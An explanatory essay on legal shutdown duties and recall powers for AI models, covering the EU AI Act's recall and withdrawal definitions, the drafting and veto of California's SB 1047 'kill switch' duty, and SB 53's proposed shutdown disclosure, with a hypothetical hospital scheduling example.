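# Shutdown requirements and recall powers in AI law

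## The legal tools for stopping an AI system

Shutdown requirements and recall powers are legal rules for taking an AI model or product out of use. Some require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their models. Others let a public authority order a model shut down, or order a product that relies on it withdrawn from the market or recalled from customers.

Most of this law is recent. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which treats AI largely as a matter of product safety. In the same year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers in Congress and in California returned to the idea in 2026. The European rules take their vocabulary from the law on ordinary goods such as toasters. Much of the difficulty comes from applying that vocabulary to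 trained models, which can be copied at almost no cost and which many people use without ever holding a copy.

### How a model reaches its users

A developer makes a model by training it. Software runs a large amount of data through a large network of simple mathematical units and adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs improve. After training, the weights are stored in files that are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference.

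Many developers sell access to a model but keep its weights on computers they own or rent. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests, and they receive only the output. The developer can cut off one customer by closing an account, or everyone by stopping the computers that run the model.

Users often encounter a model inside someone else's product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. EU law distinguishes the model from the AI system. *Recital 97*, a page from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, reproduces the preamble's explanation that a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not itself a system until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the same test to AI agents, which carry out tasks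 with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products, and typically counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

The Act calls anyone who develops a model or system and markets it under their own name its provider, even if they charge nothing. Anyone who uses a system professionally is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

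A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads it has a complete working copy, which they can run without contacting the developer, pass on, or train on more data to produce a derivative. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, the Commission considers the means of supply irrelevant to whether an AI system is on the market, whether that is an API, the cloud, a download or a copy inside a physical product. These routes differ enormously, however, in how easily anyone can close them again.

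AI supply chains are more complicated than a line from developer to product to user. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes models that build on one another's outputs and companies that combine several models and services. It argues that these arrangements already fit poorly with the Act's assumptions about who supplies whom. An authority that stops one model may therefore break a product whose maker never dealt with the model's developer.

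### Duties, orders and release conditions

A shutdown duty requires a developer to keep the technical ability to stop its model. It applies from the start, whether or not anything has gone wrong. SB 1047 contained the best-known example. By itself, the duty does not determine when the developer must stop the model, so a developer can comply for years without ever doing so.

A shutdown order requires a developer to stop or limit a particular model, even if the developer disagrees. An official issues the order on grounds set out in a statute. Legislatures can give officials this power without also requiring developers to build the means to shut a model down, but then a developer may be unable to carry out an order. If legislatures enact only the requirement, officials may lack the power to make a developer use its off switch.

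Product law has long had two more specific measures. Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while recall deals with the units customers already have. In the EU, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that breaches the Act, within 15 working days at most, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. A company may also act without being ordered to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on product checks, calls this a "voluntary measure", so a news report of a recall does not necessarily mean that an authority ordered it.

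A release condition is something a developer must show before it may lawfully make a model available, so it takes effect earlier than any of these. It can be much less demanding than a licence. For example, under the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), which covers most mains-powered equipment, a manufacturer may sell a toaster only if it does not endanger people, domestic animals or property when used properly. The manufacturer must write technical documentation, assess the toaster against the directive's safety objectives, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark. No official approves the toaster, and the directive does not require an outside body to examine it.

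The AI Act also uses conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, which are those with uses that the Act singles out for strict requirements. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the regulation's text.

A product that fails a release condition never reaches users, so there is nothing to recall. Once a product has passed, the condition can no longer stop it, and if it later proves dangerous the authority needs an order, a withdrawal or a recall. The tools can overlap, though. A legislature could require developers to demonstrate a working off switch before release, and that requirement would be both a shutdown duty and a release condition.

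### What the EU means by withdrawal and recall

Article 3 of the AI Act defines recall and withdrawal, with identical wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* and the European Commission's *Article 3*. Point 16 defines recall as "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of an AI system that deployers already have, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Point 17 defines withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". The amendment of July 2026 changed other parts of Article 3 but not these two points.

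Both definitions concern AI systems, and neither mentions models. Regulators divide their work similarly. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities supervise AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's powers over those models come from a different part of the Act.

For products such as toasters, the 2014 directive defines recall more narrowly, as a measure to achieve "the return of electrical equipment" that the end-user already has. The definition doesn't include disabling the equipment. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, reproduced with comments from Italy in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), also defined recall only as return to the provider. The member states' governments widened the definition in a compromise text (Council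 of the EU, 2021), which added taking the system out of service and disabling its use. The proposal had defined withdrawal as preventing a system's "distribution, display and offer". The compromise text replaced this with the supply-chain wording used in the 2014 directive.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software, uses the older meaning of recall from the 2019 regulation, according to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024). A software company that sells an AI product in the EU may therefore face two definitions of "recall", and only the AI Act's expressly includes switching the product off.

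The extra words matter when an authority applies either measure to software. To withdraw a toaster, the manufacturer tells warehouses and shops to stop selling it, and the unsold toasters stay on the shelf. A hosted AI system has no stock, but refusing new customers is clearly withdrawal. It is less clear which measure covers existing customers. They already have the system, which suggests recall, but they also receive it afresh every time they send a request, which looks a lot like continuing supply. The definitions do not settle the point. It probably matters less in practice than for toasters, since a provider can close old accounts about as easily as it can refuse new ones.

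Returning a faulty toaster removes the danger from the owner's kitchen, but the owner has to hear about the fault and bring the toaster back. Customers of a hosted AI system have nothing to bring back, because the weights never left the provider's machines, so "return" is close to meaningless for such a system. "Disabling the use" fits well, because the provider can cut off every deployer within minutes without anyone's cooperation. The drawback is that all the deployers lose the system at the same moment, including those who depend on it. *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, draft guidance from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, accordingly advises organisations to decide beforehand who may start a recall and end a system's deployment, and to rehearse the whole process up to the restoration of service.

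Downloaded software is harder to recall than a toaster because a deployer who sends a file back still has the file. Taking the system out of service depends on each deployer agreeing to delete it or stop running it, unless the provider built in a remote lock and the deployer has left it in place. It can also be harder to tell which systems a recall covers. The 2014 directive requires a type, batch or serial number on electrical equipment, or on its packaging or papers, and a toaster's owner can use it to check whether a recall applies. A derivative of a downloaded model can be difficult to match to a recall because it has different weights from the original and may have a different name.

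The definition of a recall requires only a measure "aiming" at return or disablement, so a recall that retrieves just a tenth of the copies still legally counts as one. The definition also covers systems that deployers have, whereas the 2019 product regulation refers to end-users, a term that includes consumers. Under a literal reading, an app that only private individuals use has no deployers, so switching it off would not count as a recall. This gap may be small, because few popular apps are likely to have no professional users.

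These tools stop a model from producing more outputs, but they do not undo what it has already done. A shutdown does not retract messages the model has sent or remove code it has written from other companies' software. If another developer has trained a second model on its outputs, that model keeps what it learned from them. Repairing these effects is separate work, often done by people who had no part in running the model.

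### A hospital, a hosted model and a published copy

A hypothetical developer in California has trained a general-purpose model in a run that took 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $150 million of computing power. Some laws use figures like these to decide which models they cover. The developer keeps the model's weights on rented servers in the United States and Europe and sells API access to customers in both places.

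One of those customers is a software company in an EU country that makes a scheduling tool for hospitals. Each night the tool sends the model a hospital's waiting list, its staff rota and the hours when its operating theatres are free, and the model returns a proposed timetable. The tool has no backup model. It writes the timetable into the hospital's own database and sends letters to the patients. A hospital in the same country has used the tool for a year and no longer employs the clerks who did this by hand. The hospital pays the software company and has no contract with the developer.

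The developer has also published the open weights of a smaller version of the model, free, on a public model-sharing site. It runs on one good workstation. Several thousand people and companies have downloaded it, and the developer does not know who most of them are. Some have trained their copies further and put the results online under new names. The hospital's scheduling tool does not use the smaller version.

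## California's SB 1047 and the duty to be able to shut a model down

The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would have applied before training began. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between then and late August. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, as Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records, so no developer had to comply with it.

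### Which models the final bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to estimate this cost reasonably. A model's purpose did not affect whether it was covered. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted this with a Colorado bill that regulated models by business sector or application.

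These were high thresholds for 2024. In a June analysis for lawmakers, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. It also noted that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could use 10²⁶ operations and still fall below the $100 million cost threshold, which only the legislature could lower. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have reset the computing thresholds by regulation, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

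Someone could become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, meaning training it further, if this used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The legislature added the cost test in August, and anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no obligations as a developer, according to SafeSecureAI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The bill called other copies and modified versions "covered model derivatives". They included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The drafting seems to have gone wrong for fine-tuned copies. Under the literal text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 fit neither that description nor the one for a new covered model. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, and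 an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. A court could perhaps have closed the gap by treating such a copy as a covered model in its own right, since more than 10²⁶ operations went into training it.

### What the developer had to build and write down

Before training a covered model, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, as well as the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control. The capability therefore had to work during training, before any customer had used the model.

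Several of the bill's other duties required only reasonable care. The shutdown duty had no such qualification, so a developer without a working shutdown capability could not have defended itself by showing that it had tried to comply. Developers could choose the method. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. For a model on the developer's own servers, ordinary data centre controls might well have been enough, as long as someone had the authority and instructions to use them. The bill did not require developers to rehearse a shutdown, but from 2026 an outside auditor would have assessed their compliance every year.

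The bill was less clear about how long developers had to maintain the ability to shut a model down. Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised the duty as one to "build and retain" that ability, but the clause itself required developers only to implement it before training. The continuing duty has to be inferred from other provisions. A developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards annually and, while the model remained in commercial or public use, send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. A developer that had removed the ability to shut the model down could hardly have signed that statement honestly.

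Carnegie also described the ability as being for use "in the face of a critical harm", the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The shutdown clause contained no such trigger. The bill instead required the developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

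The developer also had to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", which is the closest the bill came to requiring an actual shutdown. If a developer's protocol said it would stop its model when tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, failing to stop after such a result would have broken the law. But the developer chose the conditions and could change them by a procedure it also wrote. Very weak conditions could have counted against it later, because the quality of the protocol was one factor in whether it had taken reasonable care.

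Shutting down a widely used model can also do harm. The bill required a developer enacting a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". The June committee text did not have this instruction. The instruction was weak because it did not require the developer to warn customers, keep a backup running or find out who depended on the model.

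### How the definition narrowed

The table compares SB 1047 as introduced (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the Legislature's 5 June version, the text the Assembly committee proposed for its 18 June hearing, and the final bill.

| | Introduced, 7 February | After the spring amendments, 5 June | Assembly committee text, 18 June | Passed, August |
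|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar capability | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, plus models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| What a full shutdown stops | The model, all copies and derivatives, on machines held by "a person" | The same, on machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and the model and derivatives the developer controls |
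| When the developer's duty ends | When the model receives a positive safety determination | When the model qualifies for a limited duty exemption | No such end point | No such end point |
| Cluster operator's off switch | For an emergency | For an emergency | For resources used to train or run the customer's models | The same |

The original definition covered every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones, but it is unclear who "a person" was. If the phrase meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown, a developer needed to shut the model down only on the machines it held itself. If it meant anyone, a developer needed to shut down every downloaded copy in the world, which no developer of an open-weight model could promise to do.

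The June version replaced "a person" with the developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded any covered model obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes this exclusion to supporters of open-source models, who worried that only a closed model could meet the requirement. An open licence fits the exception because anyone who accepts the terms may use the model. But many customers of hosted models also accept standard terms without negotiating, so a developer might have argued that much of its API business was outside the shutdown duty. That argument would be weaker if the developer reserved the right to refuse customers.

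The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly committee replaced the licence test with a test of whether the developer controlled the derivative. Because the bill now defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, the shutdown duty no longer covered downloaded copies. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

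The committee's version applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model, so a developer that had sold its only copy of the model to another company might still have had to be able to stop it. The final bill added the control test to the covered model. The committee's version also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three items, which might have let a developer comply by being able to stop training alone. The final bill changed "any of" to "all of".

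### A duty that ended when the model was judged safe

Early versions of the bill required a developer to have an off switch only while its model's safety was in doubt. As introduced, the bill required the switch before training and "until that covered model is the subject of a positive safety determination". To make that determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was roughly the ability to enable harms such as mass casualties in a way that would be much more difficult without such a model. The developer also had to account for changes others might make to the model after training.

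A developer could make this determination before or after training. It could do so before training if it expected the model to perform worse, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had a determination. Otherwise, it could build in a way to shut the model down, meet the other safety requirements, train the model and then test it. If the results supported the determination, the shutdown duty ended. If they didn't, the developer could still release the model with suitable safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk remained, but it had to keep the ability to shut the model down.

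The developer made the determination itself, without official approval, and filed a certificate with a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division. An unreasonable determination did not free the developer from its duties, but normally only an investigation or an accident would have shown that it was unreasonable. By 8 April the California Legislature had added a rule for honest mistakes made before training. A developer counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the requirements, including the off switch. The bill itself, rather than the developer's protocol, therefore specified a situation in which a model had to stop.

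The California Legislature's 16 April version of the bill renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". In June the standard changed from reasonably excluding a hazardous capability to providing "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one. The Assembly committee then proposed abolishing the exemption, and Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

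The committee gave two reasons, and the second is better. It first quoted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to test a model before they were allowed to train it. That complaint was wrong, because a developer without an exemption could train its model as soon as it had met the safety requirements, and could seek the exemption afterwards. The second reason was that the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

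The new definition relaxed the shutdown duty by excluding copies that other people held. Removing the exemption made the duty stricter at the same time, because a developer could no longer give up its ability to shut a model down by concluding that the model was safe.

### The companies that rent out the computers

The bill imposed separate duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as a set of machines with very fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, which real training never quite reaches, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records.

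The operator also needed policies and procedures for implementing the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources training or running models under the customer's control. The original version of the bill limited this to "an emergency", which it didn't define. The final version dropped that limit and did not specify who could ask an operator for a shutdown or whether the customer would get any notice.

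This meant that if the developer of a model running on rented machines could not or would not shut it down, the company that owned the machines would at least be technically able to. The company's method was less precise because it acted on computing resources, so it could also stop other models that the same customer ran on those machines, including small ones that the bill did not otherwise cover.

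Operators faced maximum penalties of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations, which were small amounts for companies of this size.

### Enforcement without a power to order a shutdown

The bill would have capped civil penalties for developers at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeated violation. These penalties would have applied only from 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A missing off switch alone would not normally have led to a fine. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) points out that a court could still have ordered the developer to correct the violation before any disaster.

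No official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill. The Attorney General could have sued a developer for violating it, and the judge could have granted an injunction or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Since the bill also prohibited developers from using a covered model or offering it to the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a judge could presumably have required a developer to take such a model offline. This would have been more difficult if the model had become dangerous through nobody's fault, because the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer was breaking the law.

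Earlier versions were more explicit about what courts could do. As introduced, the bill allowed a court to order the "full shutdown of a covered model" or the deletion of the model and its weights. In June, the Assembly committee's analysis still listed both remedies, available only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill mentioned neither, which removed the courts' clearest authority to order a shutdown. But it also stopped limiting injunctions to cases of harm or imminent threat, which gave courts more freedom to intervene early.

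Under the introduced bill, the Frontier Model Division would also have issued guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency, and on what the governor could order after proclaiming one. The guidance would have covered the governor's existing powers without creating new ones. By August, according to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, the state's remaining tasks were to update the computing thresholds, regulate audits and issue voluntary safety guidance.

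### The hospital's scheduling tool under the final text

The hypothetical developer's large model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million, would have been a covered model. Before starting the training run, the developer would have needed a way to stop it. Once the model was on sale, the developer would have needed to be able to stop every copy and modified version it ran on its servers in the United States and Europe. The developer rents those servers but decides what runs on them, which probably counts as control. If it rented enough computing power from one company to train a covered model, that company would also have needed a shutdown capability.

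The software company that makes the scheduling tool would have had no shutdown duty, because it has never trained or fine-tuned a covered model. The hospital would have had no such duty either. If the developer carried out a full shutdown, the hospital would have no new timetable and no clerks to draw one up. The instruction to consider critical infrastructure would not have helped, because it protected infrastructure in California and this hospital is in Europe. Even if the hospital were in California, the instruction would have helped only if the developer knew that the hospital relied on its model, and the developer has no contract with the hospital.

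The bill did not define "promptly" in hours or days, although it gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish changes to their protocols. A court would have had to decide whether a shutdown was prompt. Stopping a hosted model within an hour would surely have qualified. Three days might have been reasonable for an orderly shutdown of a model with a newly discovered weakness, but hardly for one that was attacking a power grid.

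If a developer had failed to build a shutdown switch and somebody was hurt as a result, the maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, plus any damages.

The duty would mostly not have applied to the smaller model that anyone can download. If the developer trained it separately with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it would not have been a covered model. If it was a derivative of the large model, the developer would have needed to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself. The *Section-By-Section Summary* states that copies other people use after the weights are released are not under the developer's control.

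Some copies are harder to classify because the bill never defined control. Suppose the developer lets a bank run the large model on the bank's own machines. If the developer can disable that copy remotely, it probably controls the copy. If it has only a contractual right to demand that the bank delete the model, its control is much less certain. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to give up their means of stopping copies, since doing so could reduce the number they had to be able to stop.

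The definition would also have excluded a stolen copy. The developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours and might have faced questions about its security, but its off switch would not have had to work on a copy it no longer controlled. The cluster operator's off switch would have helped somewhat if the thief rented a very large amount of computing power. But running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief who rented only a few machines would probably have stayed below the level at which the operator needed an off switch.

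## The dispute over SB 1047's shutdown duty and what replaced it

SB 1047 divided both the AI industry and its scientists. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 technology companies signed a letter by the startup investor Y Combinator opposing the bill. The bill's supporters included over 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of leading AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by its sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

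The shutdown duty was a small part of this argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, gave it about one page of a 14-page letter to Senator Wiener. Opponents called the duty a "kill switch", a phrase Wiener found "evocative but misleading".

### Would it have ended open-weight release?

The best-known attack came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in an opinion piece in Fortune on 6 August. Li wrote that every model above a certain threshold would have to include a kill switch, and that this would "devastate the open-source community". She argued that programmers who build on other people's published models will write less code and collaborate less if they fear that someone will delete what they have downloaded. She expected students and academic researchers to suffer too, because they depend on published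 models and have far less computing power than large companies.

Wiener had already answered a version of this objection on 1 July in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control, that he had always intended this, and that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear". The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied to Li in Fortune nine days after her article, in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), which Wiener's office helped arrange. He welcomed the shutdown duty and wrote that it was limited so that open-source developers could comply. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also told Li in an open letter that, as he understood the latest text, the duty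 stopped applying to an open-source model once it had left its developer's control.

Andreessen Horowitz read the text differently in its letter of 2 August. The firm pointed out that the words about control applied only to derivatives, so a developer would need to be able to shut down the covered model itself even without controlling it. The firm was right about the wording, which the final bill corrected, but the duty already excluded downloaded copies because they counted as derivatives. By the time of the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering models that companies "directly control".

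Li's objection to the shutdown duty was therefore mostly out of date when she published it. Her fear of deletion had some basis, because at the time the bill still allowed courts to order deletion. But such an order would have bound the developer, who could not have erased copies on other people's computers.

Other defenders of open-weight models had a stronger case because they objected to different duties. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued that the bill would penalise companies for publishing models even though they have little or no control over them after download. Mozilla (2024), the maker of Firefox, compared this to expecting the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. A letter to Wiener on the website of the House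 Science Committee Democrats warned that if original developers were liable for other people's misuse, large companies would publish fewer models and smaller companies would lose access to them.

The narrower shutdown duty did not answer these complaints. The final bill still prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and developers who cannot take a model back have more reason to worry about that before release. Bengio thought this was right. He cited an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use. "Now the model is released and we can never go back", he wrote. His example is a good argument for strict checks before release. It also shows the drawback of the exception, which left the copies that nobody could recall out of the shutdown duty.

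### Were "promptly" and "full" too vague?

Opponents often called the bill vague, but these two words do not seem to have been their main concern. Andreessen Horowitz's letter had a section on vagueness, which cited the definition of artificial intelligence and the phrase "reasonable assurance" as examples. Y Combinator complained more generally that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges". Wiener replied that anyone who found the language unclear should suggest better wording, and that he had been asking both firms for suggestions.

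The objection is still worth considering because the bill set no deadline for a shutdown. However, a single deadline would hardly have suited both emergencies and orderly closures. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that courts and agencies can settle what unclear terms mean, but argued that developers would hold back in the meantime.

That argument is stronger for "control" than for "promptly". A developer can speed up its shutdown procedure to be safe, but if it is unsure whether it controls a copy on a customer's machines, it does not know what the procedure must cover. The final bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, which dealt with one of the firm's examples, but it left "promptly" and "control" undefined.

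### Would businesses build on a model that might vanish?

Li's worry about deletion concerned downloaded models. Andreessen Horowitz raised a similar worry about customers in general, writing that startups and other businesses "may suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General ordered a developer to shut down a model. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first, though that may matter little to a customer who loses access.

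Customers of hosted models face this risk even without a shutdown law, because the developer can retire a model, close an account or go bankrupt. SB 1047 would probably have increased the risk only slightly, because it mainly required developers to have an off switch and let them write the conditions for using it. Businesses could also have read those conditions, apart from any redactions, in the developer's published safety protocol before deciding whether to depend on the model.

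Still, the objection was based on a real gap in the bill. Wiener, Bengio and Marcus explained why a downloaded model would keep working, but not what would happen to the customers of a hosted one. The final bill's instruction to consider critical infrastructure did not help ordinary businesses. The legislature could have required advance notice except in an emergency, with little burden on developers.

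Dropping the explicit court remedies may have reassured some businesses, but it did not remove the risk.

### Could the switch itself cause harm?

Andreessen Horowitz argued that, besides disrupting customers, a kill switch would make models less secure. The firm wrote that bad actors could exploit it "as easily as regulators", much as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. Developers would then have to choose between making their models vulnerable and paying large penalties.

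Whether a shutdown capability creates a security weakness depends on where the switch is. If a developer built a remote off switch into the copies of a model it gave customers, an attacker who learned how to trigger it could disable every copy at once, perhaps including copies in hospitals or power companies. That would be a serious weakness, but SB 1047 did not require this design. A developer could have met the duty by being able to stop its own servers, as their administrators already can. An intruder with administrator access could also stop those servers, whether or not the bill became law.

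The comparison with encryption is also inexact. A backdoor lets an intruder read private messages, possibly for years before anyone notices, whereas an intruder who uses a shutdown control causes an outage that people notice immediately and the developer can usually reverse. An outage can still be very harmful, so a developer would need to protect the control carefully. The bill separately required cybersecurity protections, which Andreessen Horowitz listed among the bill's burdens.

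The firm also argued, much less convincingly, that all models would need a switch, because the duty began before training, when a developer could not know whether its model would be covered. The thresholds depended on the amount and cost of computing power, and a company about to spend $100 million on it has a budget. A developer that unexpectedly extended a training run might cross the threshold partway through, but it could avoid the problem by having a way to stop the run in place from the start, which it would probably want anyway.

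### Did the duty add anything?

The replies to Li are open to the opposite objection, that if the duty covered only models a developer controlled, it mostly required an ability developers already had. Wiener came close to accepting this when he listed shutdown among the bill's "basic safety precautions". Bengio described the bill's requirements as light and close to what many leading companies had already promised voluntarily.

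Wiener and Bengio both thought such promises were worth putting into law. Wiener argued that companies may abandon voluntary commitments when their leaders change or competition increases. Bengio added that legal commitments put competitors on an equal footing. A company may also lose its ability to shut a model down unintentionally, because it can lose track of copies as it moves the model to more data centres and lets more teams run it. The annual audit required by the bill might have caught this.

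For a single model on one company's servers, the objection is largely correct. The duty would have added more for a model with many copies, or for one still in training, when a developer might be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. The duty's main practical effect might have come from the accompanying requirement to write down when a shutdown would happen. The amendments strengthened the objection, because each change that narrowed the duty to protect open-weight models also brought it closer to what developers could already do.

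### A veto on other grounds

Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom in August to veto the bill, Fortune (2024) reported, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention shutdown, a kill switch or open-source models. He summarised the bill as requiring developers to put "certain safeguards and policies in place". His main objection was to the size thresholds. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.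 Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

We can therefore infer little from the veto about what Newsom thought of shutdown duties. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed these points while there was still time to change the bill.

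Newsom's preference for rules based on use would be hard to turn into a shutdown duty. Unlike SB 1047, a use-based law might cover the company that makes the hospital scheduling tool. That company can switch off its tool but not the underlying model, which would go on serving everyone else. To stop the model, the law would still need to place a duty on the developer.

On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office named Li, the kill switch's most prominent critic, as one of three experts who would help lead the state's work on new safeguards (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that Li also had her own AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million.

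### SB 53 and the disclosure that disappeared

The experts' working group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener used its recommendations to shape SB 53, a new bill that relied on transparency without requiring developers to adopt specific safety measures. In July the Assembly's privacy committee, which had rewritten SB 1047's shutdown duty the year before, proposed a much milder version of that duty for SB 53.

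SB 53 already required large developers to publish a safety protocol. An amendment in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would also have required the protocol to disclose whether the developer could "promptly shut down copies" of models that it owned and controlled. The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement, so a developer could have complied by answering no. The amendment excluded open-weight models because, in the committee's view, nobody can fully shut them down "under any circumstance".

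This avoided most of the objections of 2024. A developer that considered an off switch dangerous did not have to build one, and a developer of open-weight models had nothing to disclose about copies it had given away. A company that could already stop its models could have complied by writing one sentence, and customers and officials would have learned which companies could not stop theirs. They would also have had some reason to trust the disclosures, because the bill prohibited materially false statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk. Under the committee's proposed penalties, knowingly making such a statement could have cost a developer up to $100,000, or more if it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

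The disclosure would have revealed little about how well a switch worked, because the amendment did not require the developer to say when it had last tested the switch. The amendment also covered only copies that the developer both owned and controlled, so it seems to have left out a model that a company ran under licence from someone else.

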